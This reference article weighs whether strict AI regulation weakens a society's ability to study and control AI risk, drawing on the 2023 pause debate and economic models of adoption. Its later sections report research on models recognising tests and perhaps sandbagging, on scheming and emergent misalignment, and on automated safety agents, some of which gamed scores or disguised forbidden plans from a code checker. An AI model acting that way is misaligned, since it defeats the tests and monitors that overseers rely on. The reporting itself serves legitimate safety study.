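# Whether heavy AI regulation makes a society less able to understand and control AI risks

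## What the dispute is about

Governments regulate artificial intelligence partly to limit the harm it can do. Some critics think strict rules can defeat this purpose. They argue that a country that restricts AI heavily loses the researchers, companies and access to AI systems it needs to study the dangers, and so becomes less able to deal with them. Supporters of early restriction reply that a slower pace gives research and oversight time to catch up with the technology, and that the law can require companies to share knowledge they would otherwise keep to themselves. Both sides mostly want a society that can understand and control AI, but they disagree about whether strict rules make that more or less likely.

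A 2026 case illustrates the critics' worry. Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of cybersecurity risks and gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, calls the European Union's AI rules the most comprehensive in the world. Yet it reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place in the programme so that it could examine the threat. Anthropic then released a version with safeguards, Fable 5, and three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide. The block on Fable 5 lasted some weeks and disrupted businesses and governments across Europe, according to The Recursive's *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*.

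Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023, illustrates the opposite worry. It sent some users aggressive and even threatening messages. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. Other researchers could have used that information, but Microsoft had no public-relations reason to share it.

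### Terms, and four things a rule can restrict

*Heavy regulation* means binding rules that forbid or delay the training, release or study of AI systems, or make it expensive. A law that only requires companies to report something is not heavy, even if the reports are long. *Capacity* means the people, institutions, computing power and access to models that a society can use to find out what AI systems do and act on it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Safety research* is work on finding, explaining and reducing the ways AI systems cause harm.

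Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a compulsory nutrition label is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it strengthens the case for process rules that make companies document and report. Their distinction doesn't quite match the one between heavy rules and disclosure rules. A required independent risk assessment is process regulation, but it is also heavy if the developer has to delay releasing the model until the assessors finish.

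Much depends on which activity a rule restricts. A limit on training prevents a model from being created. Bullock (2026) describes a strict version, which restrains the development of frontier models until developers can adequately prove their systems safe. Such a rule avoids the model's dangers, but people also lose whatever they could have learned by examining it.

If regulation limits the release of a model, the company's staff can still study it, but academics and foreign agencies cannot unless the company or the law gives them access.

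Limits on *publication* let researchers investigate but stop them from sharing what they find. The United States, for example, put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions.

Finally, a rule can restrict *testing*, for instance by exposing outsiders to lawsuits when they probe a model for faults. The model remains just as dangerous, but fewer people know about the danger. The only gain in safety is that fewer tests go wrong. The claim that regulation reduces knowledge may therefore be true of only some clauses in a statute.

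### The capacity argument

The argument that heavy regulation weakens a society's hold on AI has four steps:

1. Heavy rules shrink a country's AI research and industry.
2. A smaller industry leaves the country with fewer experts and less access to the strongest models.
3. With fewer experts and less access, the country understands AI's dangers less well.
4. A country that understands the dangers less well controls them less well.

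Writers who favour the conclusion often defend only one step of the argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that rules damage industry. It expects American regulation to put the country at a disadvantage against China and to protect large companies from smaller ones that cannot afford to comply. It also counts foreign researchers among the country's main assets. Its concern is economic leadership, and it does not claim that a smaller industry would leave Americans ignorant of what AI can do. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) come closer to the question of knowledge in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. They argue that markets already invest too little in innovation, and that overly strong rules would worsen the shortfall and reduce experimentation.

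The claim about industry would fail if countries with heavy rules kept their researchers and companies, or if a weak industry had other causes. Europe is the natural test case, but the evidence there is hard to interpret. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes Europe's difficulties to persistent underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* reports an expert view that some of the causation runs the other way, because the European Commission lacked the money for large-scale investment and used the regulatory powers it had. If that is right, Europe would have both heavy rules and a small industry even if the rules had done no damage. Comparing Europe with America therefore proves little, and it would be more informative to compare similar companies before and after a rule.

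The argument that a country needs its own AI industry to gain expertise and access would fail if its government could hire experts and examine the strongest models without having the developer at home. Governments can sometimes do this. CEPS cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with no power to regulate frontier models, in which an early version of Mythos, an American model, completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks over 70 percent of the time. Governments can therefore get access to foreign models, though it matters whether they get it by right or as a favour.

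Less access would do little harm to understanding if researchers could learn what they need from older models, from models that anyone can download, or from what foreigners publish. CEPS, drawing on the 2026 Stanford AI Index, puts the lead of the best closed model over the best open one at only 3.3 percent on a public leaderboard. (A small gap in a general ranking could still hide a large gap in some dangerous skill.)

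Governments can sometimes control what they do not understand. A limit on computing power, for example, requires a way to measure computing power but little theory. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy for risk until government agencies can evaluate models well. But wanting to act does not guarantee control. CEPS recounts that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, while the model's weights, the numerical file needed to run it, stayed free to download.

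### The argument for early restriction

The opposing case has three parts:

1. Restriction slows the growth of danger.
2. The time gained lets research and institutions catch up.
3. Rules compel companies to disclose what they know.

The case for disclosure is somewhat separate, since a duty to report can produce knowledge without slowing anything down. Casper and colleagues are its clearest defenders, and they do not ask for a halt to development. The argument from time has other advocates, including the signatories of the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read the journalist Derek Thompson as a more recent advocate, who thinks AI is different enough from earlier technologies to justify restrictions on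 what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists, disagree with him. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Their main practical objection is that restriction would delay dangerous abilities only briefly. The core techniques are well known and rivals can match the most advanced models within months, so a longer delay would take increasingly intrusive measures, such as licences for each release, limits on downloadable models, and conceivably limits on where researchers may move. Cato also expects AI to advance whatever Western governments enact.

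If this objection is right, the claim that restriction slows danger fails. But it would also weaken the capacity argument. If downloadable models trail the frontier by a few months, a country whose regulations have driven out its AI industry can still study models that are only a few months behind, so the loss of access looks much less serious.

Delay alone does not build institutions, so the claim about catching up would fail if nobody used the extra time. The evidence Kapoor and Narayanan give for the United States is discouraging, since they find no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

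One argument for mandatory disclosure is that, without a duty to document dangers, companies have reason to keep them off paper. An opposing lawyer may later show a jury what a company wrote down, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about this. The fifteen measures they propose include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They would also let courts compare one developer's documents with those of its peers, so that the reports do not become a formality. The case for disclosure would fail if the reports contained nothing new to outsiders, or if companies stopped looking for dangers they would have to report. The second possibility deserves some weight, because companies would still fear lawsuits after a reporting law passed.

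### Wildavsky and Collingridge

Both arguments predate the AI they are now applied to. The capacity side takes its theory of learning from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) describes the two strategies Wildavsky contrasted. They are *anticipation*, in which a central regulator screens new ventures to prevent errors, and *resilience*, in which many people try things on a small scale, some of them fail, and everyone learns to cope. He argued that public policy had come to demand "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything new until they can show that it will do no harm. Yet much of the knowledge about harm comes only from trials and use. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, he valued small ventures because they let people discover a danger before society has committed itself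 to a response.

Wildavsky did allow for exceptions, preferring anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. His case for spreading risk over many parts of a system also assumed that the parts fail independently, so that a backup still works when one part breaks. That assumption is doubtful when thousands of companies use the same AI model.

Short also objects that scientific study and careful monitoring revealed many "new" hazards, so society can learn about harm through research as well as by suffering it. He adds that the monitoring might never have happened if governments had not played a more active part than Wildavsky wanted.

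Some current writers on AI share Wildavsky's view. Adam Thierer's essay for the Technology Liberation Front, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), argues that making precaution the default for AI keeps people from learning how to improve a design after it goes wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan use Wildavsky's word "resilience" and cite computer security as an example. Worms and viruses did billions of dollars of damage. The remedy was to pay people for reporting flaws, patch software faster and let defenders use the same automated tools as attackers, without restricting access to computers or the internet. They concede that the transition was rough and that government action to improve security might have prevented some of the harm.

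David Collingridge is harder to assign to a side. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma, which Genus and Stirling quote in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people know too little early on because a new technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products and spread it through the economy.

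Advocates of early restriction emphasize the second half of the dilemma. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, has published a version of their argument that American authorities tend to wait to regulate an industry until it is large enough to matter, and that by then it is powerful enough to shape its own rules, as the crypto industry has done.

Opponents of early regulation argue that early rules are based on ignorance and then become entrenched. Lawfare published a warning that today's regulatory mistakes will become obstacles that outlast the technology they were meant for. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) suggests that one can regard regulation itself as a technology, with its own benefits and risks. China's first rules for generative AI were soon obsolete, even in their vocabulary, according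 to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*. But the authorities replaced them in less than a year, so the mistake did not become entrenched there.

Collingridge's remedy favours neither side. He wanted decisions that are easy to correct, which meant taking small steps, keeping fixed costs low and leaving several options open. He also warned that competition between firms or nations narrows the options, because everyone rushes to improve the same design instead of exploring others. Under his test, both permissive and restrictive decisions about AI can fail. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. A government can lift a ban on training in a day, but that will not bring back researchers who have emigrated in the meantime. How reversible a restriction is therefore depends on whether the capacity argument is true.

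*Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) announced in April 2026, proposes a way to avoid choosing between precautionary regulation and the market. They advise governments to avoid over-regulating for now while building the power to regulate well later. They argue that the precautionary approach may drive development to countries with less oversight, and that companies left to the market invest too little in safety because of competitive pressure. They also argue that institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for the risks to become clear will start too late. They want reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and the public capacity to test models before release, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost.

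The proposal challenges the capacity argument's assumption that expertise has to come from a domestic industry, since a government can pay for its own testers. But ENISA lacked permission, which money would not have solved. Winter and Bullock's list includes mandatory testing by government, which would supply the permission, but if a developer has to wait for the results before releasing its model, that is also heavy regulation.

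## Whether safety research needs the newest models

The capacity argument assumes that people learn about AI's dangers mainly from the strongest models. That assumption became the subject of a public dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was then about a week old. The letter called for a public pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it.

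The signatories wanted to limit training but let research continue. They wanted companies and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and developers to work on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. They also asked governments for new regulators and public money for safety research. The plan makes sense if researchers could still learn a good deal from GPT-4 and its predecessors.

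### Belrose's objection

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, replied later in 2023 that a pause would make safety research worse. She argued that engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they make it safe by watching how it behaves, correcting it and watching again. During a pause, they could do this only with models at GPT-4's level or below. Belrose thought developers could already make those models behave well, so repeating the process would teach them little.

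That judgement depends on what counts as behaving well. Users could trick GPT-4 into harmful answers with prompts known as jailbreaks. Belrose did not count this as a failure of alignment, which she understood as getting a model to try to do what its operator wants. She pointed out that well-meaning people can be manipulated too. But anyone who counts jailbreaks as a safety problem would still have had plenty to study in GPT-4.

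She also expected a pause to bring back the conditions before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and in her view most of this came to nothing. But researchers during a pause in 2023 would have had GPT-4, which weakens the comparison. The history suggests that safety research needs some capable model to work on, though it doesn't show that it needs the newest one.

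Belrose also doubted that safety research could flourish if general progress stopped. Her example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method made language models less harmful but also turned them into useful assistants, so a rule against improving models might prohibit it.

The last step in Belrose's argument concerns what happens when a pause ends. Most proposals restricted training but not chip research, and she assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. After a ten-year pause, or four doublings, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing. If developers used it all at once, models would improve abruptly, and researchers would have little time to study one before the next arrived. This objection applies to pauses that last for years. The six-month pause in the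 letter is only a fifth of a doubling, so the same money would buy about 15 percent more computing when it ended.

Two weeks before the letter, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had made a fuller case for working on the strongest models. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes unpredictably, and that the most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only with large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers have to see how such methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work with large models can prove it.

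Anthropic has a stake in this question, since it calls the need for safety research on the newest models a major reason for its own existence. But it admits that such work could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. A limit on training would have prevented that research, but a limit on release would not have.

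### Replies to Belrose

Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023. If everyone shared his views, he would have wanted a worldwide halt that covered chips as well as training. It would last until researchers knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and then another halt might follow. The whole sequence could take decades. This approach would keep Belrose's cycle of testing and correcting, but with a long wait between generations of models. Because it would cover chips, it would also avoid most of the sudden jump she feared.

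He was much less sure about the pauses that governments might really adopt. He thought an American moratorium with broad public support would probably be good, even without international enforcement, but that a pause by executive order, which the next president might cancel, would be bad. Belrose also based much of her case on the pauses she considered realistic, in which some countries would not take part and some research would move abroad. So part of their disagreement is about politics, and new findings about old models would not settle that part.

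Karnofsky also argued that making a model in order to study it can itself cause harm. Developers often make a finished model more capable, for instance by giving it new tools or training it a little further. A model that looks safe when its training ends may therefore become dangerous later, and if someone has stolen the weights by then, nobody can withdraw it. Belrose's cycle works as long as people can survive and correct the errors, and Wildavsky favoured small trials for a similar reason.

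Another contributor to the 2023 debate proposed a *conditional pause*, which begins when a model shows a specified dangerous ability. Suppose the ability is to copy itself and keep running without human help. Testers break this into smaller tasks. If a model can do, say, 80 percent of them with 80 percent reliability, its developer has to stop making stronger models until it can show that the danger will not arise.

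Such a pause would start later than the one in the letter, so researchers would have stronger models to study while it lasted. Evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, and the public might tolerate a longer halt. The proposal's author conceded that a fixed ban is easier to explain and harder to game. A conditional pause could also begin too late, and the author would set the threshold low to reduce that risk. But testers can examine a model only after someone has trained it, so this rule would not prevent all of the danger that Karnofsky described. It also depends on tests that accurately measure what a model can do.

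### Models that recognise tests

Newer models have made that harder because they can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, in which case a conditional pause might never begin.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest of each company's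 closed models scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83.

Anthropic's scores rose further, from 0.76 to 0.89, but the series starts with Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models, so size may explain some of the rise. Differences between the models that had produced the real-use records accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings of those records. That was enough to change the ranking, so the team had to correct for it. Even the lowest score is far above chance, so slightly older models could already do the task, though the newest ones do it better.

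Li and colleagues asked models to identify tests, so their study does not show how often models do this unprompted or act on it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 percent of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The same paper describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable.

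These cases support Anthropic's position. An institute with access only to older models could spend years refining a test without knowing that the newest models can detect that they are being tested.

Researchers can still learn a lot about evaluation awareness from smaller models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for it in 37 models that anyone can download. The largest had 32 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Models with 2 billion or fewer did little better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by between 0.05 and 0.17, while making it ten times larger added only about 0.07. This is useful because developers choose how to train a model as well as how large to make it.

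Because the models were downloadable, the team could also examine their internal activity. They concentrated on two of Google's Gemma models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and found activity that differed between tests and real use. Altering this activity changed the models' behaviour on three tasks, while random alterations had no such effect. Much of the models' apparent awareness of being tested was shallow, and some labelled almost anything formatted like a benchmark question as a test. When the team varied the format and purpose of the prompts separately, the best score fell to 0.622.

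However, findings from small models may not hold in large ones. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports on 11 models from three families. In two of the families, the internal signal of evaluation awareness did not grow steadily with size, and in some cases it weakened. It also peaked at an earlier stage of processing in the larger models, so someone who had studied only the small ones would have looked for it in the wrong place.

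### A failure that small models reproduce

The case for older and smaller models is stronger for studying *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. This matters for safety because a company could damage a model's general conduct through a small mistake in its training data.

Researchers can produce the failure on purpose. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three versions of a model, each trained on bad advice in one subject (medicine, finance or sport). The experimenters asked each version 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The medical and sports versions gave misaligned answers about 27 percent of the time, and the finance version about 35 percent. All three were also more likely than the original model to produce a fixed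 set of bad answers. This second result is not fully independent evidence, because the bad answers came from the medical version.

None of this requires a frontier model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained on the same three kinds of bad advice. It compared each model's internal activity before and after this narrow training and found that the training leaves traces people can read. An auditor might use such traces to discover what a developer had trained a model on. The traces do not fully explain why training on bad medical advice should affect a model's answers on other subjects.

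One of Belrose's own arguments, applied to work of this kind, counts against her. She was optimistic about AI safety partly because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. But outside researchers have that access only to models they can download. A university studying how a failure works may learn more from a small model it can inspect and change than from a frontier model it can only query.

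The method is limited, though, because the experimenters already knew what to look for. They could create emergent misalignment in a small model because others had described it.

### New models as safety researchers

The newest models can do some safety research as well as be its subject. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could repair ten alignment failures, each in a small open model. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three authors have ties to the company.

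| Failure | What the faulty model does | Model under repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
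| Deception | Says under pressure what it "knows" to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Meets the letter of a goal and misses its purpose | Qwen3.5-2B |
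| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. All five could read one another's results. They continued until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

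A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 closed a quarter of the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks per failure, and the scoring combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method got zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The rules disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model or training on the benchmarks.

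For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

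The contest favored the agents. Only they could try an idea, see the result and revise it, a process Belrose thought safety research depends on. Their score for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, enough for luck alone to raise the top score somewhat, while the people had about four ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues accept this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A better-supported conclusion is that the agents can search through many methods cheaply, since they cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150.

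Some agents cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most of them from agents that resubmitted the same work hoping to score higher by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that checked their code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt.

A pause in 2023 would have prevented Claude Opus 4.8, but it probably wouldn't have affected the small models in the table, since the letter objected only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. The experiment used Opus 4.8 as the researcher, and weak models were enough as test subjects. The main experiment tried no other model as the researcher, so it doesn't show how much worse an older model would have done.

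A smaller trial suggests that a model doing safety research need not be stronger than the model it repairs. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, which ranked slightly above Sonnet 5 in general ability and had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. If that result holds up, each generation of models might help repair the next, though the audit covered only the same ten failures.

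A program could score all these tasks, but much safety research cannot be scored this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe that an unsafe model was safe. A stronger model could make this worse if its mistakes were more persuasive, so researchers with better tools will not necessarily understand the risks better.

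### Matching the question to the model

Whether a researcher needs a new model depends on the question. An older or smaller model is usually enough for studying how a known failure works or beginning to look for a repair, and it is often better if the researcher can download it. But somebody still has to test the repair on the model that people will use. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested only increases in model size of less than fivefold, starting from models that were tiny by 2026 standards.

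Researchers need access to a new model to find out whether that model is dangerous, or whether it recognizes a particular test as a test. They also need new models to discover failures that nobody has described yet. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models or were too slight to measure in weaker ones. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which older models could not do reliably enough for anyone to see what goes wrong.

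How much safety research loses from a ban on training also depends on whether other countries stop training. If every country stopped, there would be no newer models with dangers to understand. Researchers could use the pause to study questions that only require existing models, though anything they failed to learn without newer ones would matter once training resumed. If only one country stopped, new models would still appear elsewhere and expose its citizens to many of the same risks. Its researchers would have to study foreign models. The ban would allow this, but it would give foreign companies no reason to grant them access.

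## What economic models say about learning from use and learning by waiting

The arguments about a pause depend partly on how people discover that a technology is harmful. Limiting its use keeps them from finding out if they learn mainly by using it, but gives them time to find out if they can learn in a laboratory or by waiting. Economists have tried to make this disagreement precise with mathematical models. These models can show how good research has to be before waiting for it is worthwhile, but they can't show which kind of learning applies to AI.

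Most of these models concern the adoption, or use, of a technology, so they are more relevant to limits on release than to limits on training. Use and training are easy to confuse. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, treats the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter as a call to pause adoption, but the letter asked only for a pause in training, which would have left people free to use GPT-4.

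### When time alone reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors. In this "disaster", every sector already using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. One of their examples is schools, where it may be impossible to withdraw language models once pupils have them, even if the models clearly harm learning.

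In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. People grow more confident that none is coming as time passes without one, at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the speed is the same mostly for simplicity, but they also think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in full use.

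If the assumption holds, early use produces output but no extra information, and it creates a risk that society will be unable to stop using the technology later. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up once people are fairly sure that it is safe.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of a disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average, that half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, by which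 time the chance of a disaster has fallen to about 3 percent.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. There are two reasons to wait longer for a better technology. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. And when its benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a delay now loses relatively little. The result holds only if the damages are large, as Acemoglu and Lensman state in the summary of the version published in 2024. They also admit huge uncertainty about the right numbers, so the 40 years should not be read as a forecast.

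The model also supports early restriction because companies bear only part of the damage they cause. They therefore adopt the technology too quickly, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt it first. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date and leave the others unrestricted. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation.

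However, the capacity argument cannot arise in this model, because a ban on use does not slow learning and the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge at the end of their paper that early adoption may in practice help people learn, though it may also increase the risks. They suggest studying experiments in a few sectors in later work.

### When use reveals the harm

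Gans changed the assumption about learning and got a different answer. His model has two periods and a *planner*, an imaginary government that wants the best result for society. The planner decides how widely people use AI in each period. Five symbols describe the problem:

- **b** is the benefit of full use in one period.
- **d** is the damage from full use in one period if the technology is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would want a technology they knew to be harmful.
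- **µ** is the probability of harm as the planner sees it at the start.
- **δ** is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **λ** is the chance that a laboratory detects a real harm in one period.

Using the technology at half its full level brings half the benefit and half the damage. A planner who could never learn anything would adopt it if the benefit, b, is greater than the expected damage, µd. Gans calls planners optimistic if they think b is greater than µd, and pessimistic if they think µd is greater.

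Under *learning by doing*, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the scale of use, x, where x = 1 is full use. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the estimated probability of harm from µ to µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx). Under *lab learning*, Gans's translation of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, λ replaces x in that formula, so the planner learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology.

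Adoption is *reversible* if the planner can reduce use to zero in the second period, and *irreversible* if second-period use cannot fall below its first-period level.

If adoption is reversible, learning by doing strengthens the case for early use. Even a moderately pessimistic planner adopts the technology fully at once, accepting an expected loss to find out whether it is safe. When the learning happens in a laboratory instead, planners don't need to adopt early to get this information, so the pessimist waits one period for the laboratory's result, while the optimist still adopts at once.

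If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes the optimistic and pessimistic planners act more alike. The optimist may start on a smaller scale to avoid getting stuck with a harmful technology, while a mildly pessimistic planner may allow some use to learn from it. If they learn in the lab instead, the optimist holds back and the pessimist still has no reason to start early.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, describes Gans as reversing the precautionary argument. This is fair where people can learn about harm only through use, but his results for irreversible adoption are more cautious, and so is his advice. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that the unintended consequences of AI will probably be hard to undo. He recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited,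 instead of a pause.

The kind of learning that works depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work well when a product behaves in use as it did in the test, as drugs and building materials often do, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. A laboratory might also hold back something useful. For example, generative AI may demotivate students at first by making assessment harder, but help them later with personalised teaching. Models that can detect when they are being tested are another reason to doubt that laboratory results will carry over to ordinary use.

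Gans still wants governments to make laboratories better at detecting harm, since this may be the cheapest way to learn. He also considers spending on defences that reduce the harm d, such as cybersecurity. If people learn by doing, these defences partly replace learning, because discovering a harm is worth less when the harm is smaller. A society can therefore gain some control over a danger without understanding it better.

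### A worked example

Gans's symbols can be used to work out how good a laboratory must be to be worth waiting for. In this example, b = 1, d = 4, µ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, which are this reference's own numbers.

In the first period, full use is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, so a planner who could never learn anything would refuse the technology. But if adoption is reversible and people learn by doing, full use shows whether the technology is harmful, and the planner withdraws it if so. There is a 0.7 chance that it is harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. Adopting at once is worth −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43.

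Now suppose the planner waits for the laboratory, gaining and losing nothing in the first period, and adopts the technology in the second unless the laboratory has found harm. Adopting in the second period without any information would again be worth −0.2. The laboratory finds harm with probability 0.3λ, which saves the planner a net loss of 4 − 1 = 3. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × (−0.2 + 0.9λ), which is more than adopting at once only if λ is above about 0.75.

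If adoption is irreversible, full use loses an average of 0.2 per period, or 0.38 in total after discounting. A smaller start also has an expected loss, about 0.07 at 38 percent of full use. Waiting is worth the same as before, because the planner commits only after hearing from the laboratory. The best alternative is now never to adopt, which is worth zero, so waiting is better once λ is above about 0.22.

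| λ | Value of waiting | Best choice if adoption is reversible | Best choice if adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
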